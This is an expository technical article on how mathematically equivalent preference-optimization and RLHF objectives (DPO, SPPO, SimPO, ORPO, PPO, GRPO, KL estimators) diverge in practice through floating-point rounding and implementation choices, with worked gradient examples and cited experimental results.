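# When equivalent training objectives give different results: numerics and implementation in preference optimization and RLHF

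## Background: preference losses, policy gradients and floating-point arithmetic

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning adjust a language model after its initial training on text, so that its responses match what people prefer or what an automatic check accepts. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each method trains the model to reduce a number called the loss, and a program computes the loss and its gradient in rounded arithmetic on parallel hardware. Training runs that use the same loss on paper can produce different models. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles several times with the same loss, data and random seed, changing only the micro-batch size, which is the number of responses the GPU processes at once. The finished model admitted 19% of its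 failures when trained with micro-batches of one response and 85% with micro-batches of sixteen.

### Preference optimization

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response of $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The model under training is the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The log-probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens:

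$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

RLHF in its original form pursues the goal

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r$ is a reward model, a separate network that developers train on human comparisons, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy differs from that copy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the difference.

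Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that maximizes this goal has a closed form: its probability for $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $Z(x)$ is a normalizing sum over all possible responses, far too expensive to compute. It turns out not to matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about human comparisons, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss over a dataset of triples, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and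 a rejected response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and $m_\theta$ is the preference margin. The gradient is

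$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ weights the pair. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Once a pair's margin reaches 5, its weight is below 0.01 and the pair hardly affects training.

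This computation takes a few lines of code, which Lambert reproduces in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook. The code takes four summed log-probabilities (two responses, each under the policy and under the reference model), subtracts them to get the unscaled margin, multiplies it by $\beta$ and applies the logarithm of the logistic function.

### Policy gradients

DPO learns from a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own, and each response gets a reward $R(x,y)$, either from a reward model or from a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. Picking a token at random is a discrete choice with no derivative, so nobody can differentiate through the sampling itself. The REINFORCE estimator gets around this with the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

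$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training programs estimate this average from a batch of sampled responses. They usually replace the reward with the advantage $A=R-B$, where $B(x)$ is a baseline. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expectation unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

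Automatic differentiation software needs an objective to differentiate, but REINFORCE supplies only a gradient estimator. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual solution, which is to implement the objective $\log\pi_\theta\cdot A$, whose derivative is the estimator when $A$ is held constant. The value of this objective reveals very little about training progress.

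The trick has a limit. Taking many steps on the same samples often produced destructively large updates, as Schulman and colleagues report. Their method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), replaces the log-probability with the policy ratio and clips it:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad J_{\mathrm{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

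Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples, $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over the sampled tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, 0.2 in the best of their settings. The clip function forces the ratio into the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token has a positive advantage and its ratio is above 1.2, the objective is flat and the gradient is zero, so this term does not raise the token's probability further. If the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1.2, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pulls the ratio down.

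At the first update after sampling, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ are the same policy. Every ratio $\rho_t$ is then exactly 1, and its gradient equals the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$. So the PPO objective and the plain policy-gradient objective have the same gradient at that point, although their values differ.

PPO normally needs a second large network, a value model, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ (64 in the original experiments), and the other members of the group serve as the comparison:

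$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

$R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, std is the standard deviation, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the policy ratio of token $t$ in response $i$. Every token of a response gets the same advantage. The KL penalty enters through a per-token estimate,

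$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

with both probabilities taken at that token.

Suppose a group of four responses contains one correct response. The mean reward is 0.25. If the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $G$, it is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Dividing by $G-1$, the other textbook convention, gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. The formula does not specify which convention to use.

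Feng and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). It divides by a constant instead of the response length $|y_i|$, and it omits the division by the standard deviation. The constant is important for their experiment because it gives each response the same weight however the program splits the batch.

### From a coded loss to an update

While a program computes a loss, automatic differentiation software records each elementary operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm, along with its inputs. It then works backwards from the loss to the weights, multiplying the local derivatives by the chain rule to get the gradient for every weight. This gradient is the derivative of the program as written, which may not be the derivative of the formula the programmer intended. For example, code can mark a quantity as a constant, using `detach` in the widely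 used library PyTorch, so that no derivative passes through it. An extra or missing `detach` changes the training but not the loss printed at that step.

An optimizer turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The usual choice for language models is Adam, by Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, or a close relative. For each weight Adam keeps a moving average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a moving average $v$ of its square:

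$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\delta}$$

Here $t$ counts training steps, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ default to 0.9 and 0.999 and are unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, the update barely changes because the factor cancels. A step is usually no larger than about $\alpha$.

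At the first step, $\hat m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals $|g|$, so every weight whose gradient is well above $\delta$ in magnitude moves up or down by almost exactly $\alpha$, however small that gradient is. A rounding error that flips the sign of a nearly zero gradient therefore moves the weight a full step in the opposite direction.

### Floating-point numbers

Computers store real numbers in a fixed number of bits, which they divide among a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. An ordinary floating-point number has the value

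$$(-1)^s\times2^{e}\times(1+f)$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is the exponent and $f$ is a fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1, in binary digits that make up the mantissa. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. With $p$ mantissa bits, neighbouring numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ lie $2^{e-p}$ apart, so the gaps double at each power of two. When the exact result of an operation falls into a gap, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearest number that the format contains. If two are equally near, it takes the one whose last mantissa bit is zero.

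Three floating-point formats matter for language models. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two 16-bit formats, and the table adds FP32, the standard 32-bit format.

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Mantissa bits | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 | 1.00000012 |
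| Smallest normal positive number | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Largest number | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 6.6 × 10⁴ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

FP16 has a narrow range, so small gradients round to zero during training. The standard remedy is loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before differentiation and divides the gradients by it afterwards. In a distributed run, all the machines have to agree on that factor at every step. BF16 covers the same range as FP32 and doesn't need loss scaling, which is why, according to Qi and colleagues, it became the default for training language models. However, BF16 is less precise than FP16, with values spaced eight times as far apart.

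BF16 can be too coarse to record the small weight changes made in training. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, BF16 numbers lie about 0.00012 apart. *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of 0.000001, at which Adam would move such a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step. A program that kept its weights only in BF16 would round every one of those steps away. Training programs commonly avoid this by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32. Rounding can still occur when the trainer exports the weights in BF16 to the separate program that generates responses. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that, at common learning rates, this conversion leaves the generating program tens to hundreds of steps behind.

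Rounding also breaks a rule of school arithmetic. Between 256 and 512 the BF16 numbers lie 2 apart, so BF16 has no 257. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the rule for ties selects 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. So

$$(256+1)+1=256,\qquad\text{but}\qquad 256+(1+1)=258$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can affect the result. A running total of ones stops increasing at 256 in BF16 and at 16,777,216 in FP32. The gradient of a single weight is a sum over every token in the batch, and changing the micro-batch size changes how the GPU groups the terms of that sum.

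### Three relations between objectives

Researchers use the word "equivalent" loosely for training objectives. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) calls two preference losses equivalent if they imply the same ranking of responses and the same optimal decisions. Under this definition, DPO is equivalent to nine other published methods but not to GRPO, because the weight GRPO gives to a pair of responses depends on what else is in the group. The definition is useful for classifying methods but too weak for questions about numerics, because two losses can rank all responses alike and still change the model's parameters by different amounts on the same batch. We therefore compare losses by their gradients and distinguish three cases.

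Two objectives are exactly equivalent if they give the same gradient on every batch in exact arithmetic. For example, a program can add up the gradients of 32 responses in one pass or one response at a time, and the two totals are equal in exact arithmetic if each response has a fixed weight. The runs in Feng and colleagues' micro-batch experiment were equivalent in this sense, so only rounding could have started the divergence between them.

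Two estimators are equivalent in expectation if they have the same average over samples, though they can differ on any one batch. The baseline in REINFORCE is an example. Suppose a policy chooses between response $a$, with reward 1, and response $b$, with reward 0, and the probability of $a$ is $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a single weight. At $\theta=0$ both responses have probability 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is 0.5 for a sample of $a$ and 0 for a sample of $b$, which averages to 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and either sample gives 0.25. Both versions have the correct average, but their updates differ for every sample, and more precise arithmetic would not remove the difference.

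Mistaken equivalence is the belief that two implementations compute the same objective when they do not. The PPO objective gives every sampled token the same weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five popular open-source implementations and found that all of them divide each response's loss by the response's length, which gives a token in a long response less weight than a token in a short one. This mismatch predates GRPO, which has the same division in its formula. It may be a habit from pretraining, where all sequences have the same fixed length and dividing by it is harmless.

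A divergence between two runs is easiest to diagnose by comparing their gradients at a single step, computed from the same weights and data. If the objectives are exactly equivalent, the gap between the gradients is rounding error and should shrink towards zero in higher precision. If they are equivalent only in expectation, the gap is sampling noise, which shrinks with averaging over more samples but not with higher precision. A gap that remains after both changes points to a bug, or at least to two different objectives. Finished models are much weaker evidence, since even exactly equivalent runs can end as far apart as those of Feng and colleagues.

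Changing the same setting can alter the objective in one implementation and only the rounding in another. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, describes a GRPO loss that divides by the number of tokens in the local batch only, so results vary slightly with the local batch size even when the total batch stays the same. Changing the micro-batch size under this loss changes the objective, so higher precision will not make the two runs match, whereas with Dr. GRPO's constant divisor the same change affects only the rounding.

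## Objectives that share an optimum or a value but not a gradient

Opal, an algorithm that Gaikwad applied to 33 methods, groups DPO with nine other methods. It rewrites each loss in a standard form, called the canonical form, and counts two losses as equivalent if their forms match.

Opal describes a loss as a chain of operations on the margin between two responses' scores. *Add* changes each response's score, for example by subtracting the reference model's log-probability. *Reweight* multiplies the margin by a weight. *Link* applies a function to the margin, such as the logistic loss. Operations of the same type merge, leaving one Add, one Reweight and one Link. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the margins, so Opal makes this form unique by shifting the scores to sum to zero.

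A method has a canonical form only if it meets three conditions:

- Every margin is a difference between per-response scores, so the margin of $a$ over $b$ plus the margin of $b$ over $c$ equals the margin of $a$ over $c$.
- The weight depends on the prompt and not on the particular pair.
- The link function is strictly monotone.

GRPO fails the condition on weights. Gaikwad's counterexample has four responses with rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The normalized advantages of the first two differ by 2.0 when the group contains only those two, but by about 0.9 in the full group. Of the 33 methods, 25 have a canonical form, and there are 14 different forms.

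Gaikwad notes that equivalent methods can still have gradients of different sizes, but claims in an appendix that these gradients have the same sign everywhere and vanish at the same points. Differentiating the original losses is a direct way to check this claim.

### DPO against SPPO, and SimPO against ORPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, derived SPPO from a game in which two models compete to give the preferred response. Their experiments estimate how often each response beats several others, but they also give a version for a single pair. Write

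$$a=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},\qquad b=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

so that the DPO margin is $a-b$. The two losses are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(a-b),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2$$

and their gradients are

$$\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\sigma(b-a)\,(\nabla a-\nabla b),\qquad \nabla\ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=(2a-1)\nabla a+(2b+1)\nabla b$$

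The table gives the coefficients of $\nabla a$ and $\nabla b$ at three points. A negative coefficient means that a training step raises the corresponding quantity.

| | DPO: $\nabla a$, $\nabla b$ | SPPO: $\nabla a$, $\nabla b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0,\ b=0$ (start of training) | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| $a=0.5,\ b=-0.5$ | −0.27, +0.27 | 0, 0 |
| $a=1,\ b=0$ | −0.27, +0.27 | +1, +1 |

At the start, the gradients differ only by a factor of two. With $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, SPPO's gradient is zero, while DPO's still widens the margin. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and SPPO lowers it. The claim in Gaikwad's appendix is therefore false for the losses as published.

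A little algebra shows where the grouping goes wrong:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\tfrac12\,(a-b-1)^2+\tfrac12\,(a+b)^2$$

The first term is half the loss of another method, IPO, which Gaikwad puts in a different class from DPO. The second term depends on the sum of $a$ and $b$, so no function of the margin can reproduce it. Wu and colleagues intended this behaviour, arguing that with one pair per prompt DPO guarantees only a wider gap, not that the preferred response becomes more likely. In a worked example, Gaikwad shows that the two methods have the same margin after "simplification" and assumes a Bradley-Terry comparison for both. Opal's certificate therefore applies to the simplified loss, not the one Wu and colleagues published.

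DPO and SPPO also have different optima. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, and training can set $a$ and $b$ independently. DPO's optimal margin is $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$, and SPPO's is $2\times0.9-1=0.8$. Both rank the pair correctly but imply different probabilities, so this is what the previous section calls a mistaken equivalence.

SimPO and ORPO also share a canonical form. Both drop the reference model and score a response by its average log-probability per token, $u=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, require the preferred response to win by a target margin $\gamma$. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, compare odds instead, where $P=e^{u}$ and the odds are $P/(1-P)$, and add an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response:

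$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_w-u_l)-\gamma\big),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-u_w-\lambda\log\sigma(z),\quad z=\log\frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}$$

Differentiating gives

$$\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta(u_w-u_l)\big)(\nabla u_w-\nabla u_l)$$

$$\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\nabla u_w-\lambda\,\sigma(-z)\left(\frac{\nabla u_w}{1-P_w}-\frac{\nabla u_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

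When $P_w=0.5$ and $P_l=0.25$, SimPO with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal coefficients of 0.81. ORPO with $\lambda=0.1$ has coefficients of 1.05 for the preferred response and 0.03 for the rejected one. These settings are within the ranges that the two papers used. Changing the learning rate cannot turn one update into the other, because ORPO with these settings is mostly supervised training on the preferred response.

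SimPO and ORPO also differ in benchmark scores. Meng and colleagues tuned both methods on four starting models and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model picks between responses and the score corrects for length. SimPO scored 21.5%, 32.1%, 22.0% and 44.7%, and ORPO scored 14.7%, 24.5%, 12.2% and 28.5%. On the last model, DPO, which belongs to a different class from both, scored 40.3%, much closer to SimPO than ORPO was. SimPO is Meng and colleagues' own method, which could have biased the comparison, but gaps of 7 to 16 points are hard to explain by that alone.

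Even when two losses are monotone functions of the same margin, their updates can conflict. Both gradients point the same way on any one pair, but the losses weight the pairs in a batch differently. Compare DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, on two pairs with margins 0 and 2. The logistic loss weights them 0.5 and 0.12, and the exponential loss weights them 1 and 0.14. If increasing some model parameter raises the first margin at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at a rate of 5, a step on the logistic loss decreases that parameter and a step on the exponential loss increases it. A shared canonical form can therefore guarantee the same ranking of responses after perfect training on unlimited data, but it doesn't determine the path of a real run or the final parameters.

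### Two estimators of the KL penalty

With the KL penalty, two programs can print the same average value for the same quantity and still train differently. The penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

with the prompt left out for brevity. An exact computation would have to cover every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. With $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, the two common estimators are

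$$K_1=-\log r,\qquad K_3=r-1-\log r$$

K1 is the quantity inside the expectation, so its average is correct by definition. K3, which John Schulman proposed in a blog post, is the per-token penalty in GRPO. Its extra term averages to zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=1$$

K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than K1.

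A program can use either estimator in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as early RLHF systems did with K1, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does with K3. To see what each choice does, apply the product rule to $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)K(y)$, where both factors depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[K]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta K\big]}_{\text{loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{reward}}$$

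An estimate placed in the loss contributes only the first term of the gradient, the derivative of the estimate itself, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling. An estimate placed in the reward contributes only the second term, which accounts for how the policy changes the sampling, because the policy gradient treats rewards as constants. In general, each placement therefore omits one of the two terms.

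K1 is a special case. The reference model does not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla K_1=\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

In the loss, K1 exerts no average force at all. In the reward, it gives the whole gradient.

For K3, $\nabla K_3=(1-r)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The 1 drops out on average, as for K1, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla K_3]=-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

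K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out both results and found the faulty placements in open-source code and published pseudocode. They call the swapped divergence "reverse", while other authors use that word for the original penalty. K3 in the reward gives the difference between the two gradients, which is the part that K3 in the loss leaves out.

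The policy from the previous section chooses between responses $a$ and $b$ with probability 0.5 each. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, both estimators average 0.223, which is the true divergence. The gradient of the true divergence is −0.347. The last column gives the outcomes that *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports for language models trained with each placement.

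| Placement | Expected gradient | In the example | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | −0.347 | stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | unstable |
| K3 in reward | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$ | −0.047 | collapse |
| K3 in loss | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$ | −0.300 | stable |

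Tang and Munos also examine a squared estimator, $K_2=\frac12(\log r)^2$, which has the opposite defect. Its average in the example is wrong, at 0.265, but differentiating it in the loss gives exactly the correct gradient, −0.347. The accuracy of a printed KL value is therefore no evidence of whether the penalty works.

In a response with many tokens, each token affects the penalties on later ones because it changes their context. K1 in the reward accounts for this if each token's update includes the penalties that follow it. A penalty computed token by token in the loss ignores the effect, so Tang and Munos call its gradient partial at best. With K3, each token contributes the gradient of the swapped divergence, but in contexts sampled from the policy, so the total is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

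### What the four placements did in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, with a reward for correct final answers. They sampled five responses per prompt and set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

K1 in the loss should have behaved like no penalty, and in the stable runs it did. But Llama became unstable at every coefficient except 0.1, and Qwen at some of them (the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for Qwen at 0.1). Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds noise to the gradient. The policy-gradient loss for a response is $-A\log\pi_\theta$, and adding $\beta K_1$ turns it into $-(A-\beta)\log\pi_\theta$ plus a constant. If both terms average over tokens in the same way, this is the same as raising the baseline by $\beta$. This doesn't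 change the expected gradient, but with rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, no response has a positive weight. Training then lowers the probability of nearly everything the policy samples, including correct answers.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues point to its bias and variance. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy's probability for the first has fallen to 0.01. When the policy samples that token, K1 is −3.9, so subtracting it from the reward gives a bonus that helps the token recover. K3 is +45, so subtracting it gives a large penalty that makes the token even rarer. The expected gradient of the K3 penalty is +0.44, while the true gradient is −0.05, so the penalty drives the policy away from the reference model. At first, when the policy is still close to the reference model, forward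 and reverse KL nearly agree and their gradients cancel, so K3 in the reward does little to keep the policy there.

Both of the other placements trained stably, but K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain over K3 in the loss was 6.21% on two mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%).

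Another of their experiments tests the gradient identity more directly. They put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, and trained Qwen for 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$. This version beat K3 in the loss alone and did best of all on the science questions. K3 can therefore work well with its full gradient, even though it causes collapse when used in one of those places alone.

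It's less clear how much of the gap between the stable placements comes from bias, because the same $\beta$ does not mean the same penalty strength in both, and scores fell as $\beta$ rose. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against measured divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on MATH. At small divergences, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. Even a correct penalty does not always help. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a code-reasoning task, the run with no penalty did best.

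### Why a biased penalty can still train stably

K3 in the loss works because its gradient points in a useful direction, even though its magnitude is wrong. Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the reference model. For one token, the correct gradient multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by $-\log r$, and K3 in the loss multiplies it by $1-r$. These factors have the same sign for every $r$ and are nearly equal when $r$ is near 1. At $r=0.9$, they are 0.105 and 0.100.

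The two coefficients diverge as the policy moves farther from the reference model. If the policy makes a token a hundred times as likely as the reference model does, K3's coefficient is 0.99 and the other is 4.6, so K3 in the loss restrains the policy much less. If the policy makes a token a tenth as likely, K3's coefficient is −9 and the other is −2.3, so K3 pulls the policy back much harder.

This changes the optimum when there is also a reward. The intended penalty has the optimum from which DPO starts, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. Tang and Munos show that K3 in the loss leads instead to

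$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{c-R(y)}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With two responses, rewards 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the intended policy gives the wrong response a probability of 0.0045%. Under K3 in the loss it keeps 4.75%. The swapped divergence grows without limit as the policy stops producing something the reference model produces, so the policy never quite gives up on wrong answers.

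Tang and Munos tested a policy that started far from its target by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, minimizing only the KL divergence. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but K3 in the loss barely reduced it. Gradients that accounted for the effect on later tokens did better than either. So K3 in the loss is a reasonable substitute during short, strongly regularized training, but a poor one when the policy has to move far or has already done so.

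Whether it counts as a bug depends partly on intention. Tang and Munos call it one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the direction of the divergence as a design choice and derives the loss for each direction, but it does identify an error in GRPO's formula. GRPO's samples come from the older policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so the K3 term must be multiplied by $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ to have the right average.

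This factor also repairs the gradient. Differentiating $wK_3$ gives

$$\nabla(wK_3)=w\,\big(K_3\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta+\nabla K_3\big)$$

which contains both halves of the identity. At the first update after sampling, $w$ equals 1 and the printed loss is the same with or without it. The gradient is different all the same, and only the version with $w$ follows the intended penalty for each token. Losses from Zhang and colleagues' framework reached up to 52% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against a best score of 41% for GRPO. But their runs also used different clipping and updated the reference model along the way, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the factor.

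### Constant factors and the optimizer

The mildest disagreement between two gradients is a constant factor. Shah and colleagues used a leave-one-out baseline, in which each response's baseline is the mean reward of the others in its group. GRPO and Dr. GRPO subtract the mean of the whole group. If $\bar R$ is that mean, the leave-one-out advantage is

$$R_i-\frac{G\bar R-R_i}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big)$$

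With eight samples, the leave-one-out advantages are 8/7, or about 1.14, times the group-mean advantages. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 1 with the leave-one-out baseline and 0.875 with the group mean, and each wrong response gets −0.143 or −0.125. The leave-one-out version has the correct expected gradient because each response's baseline excludes its own reward. The group mean shrinks the expected gradient to 7/8 of its true size. If all groups have the same size, the two gradients point in the same direction on every batch. If a program discards some responses and leaves groups of different sizes, the factor varies between prompts, and the directions differ too. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also rescales advantages by a factor that varies between prompts.

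With plain gradient descent, multiplying the gradient by 8/7 is the same as raising the learning rate by 14%. Adam mostly cancels it. If every gradient is $k$ times larger, the update becomes

$$\alpha\,\frac{k\hat m}{k\sqrt{\hat v}+\delta}=\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\delta/k}$$

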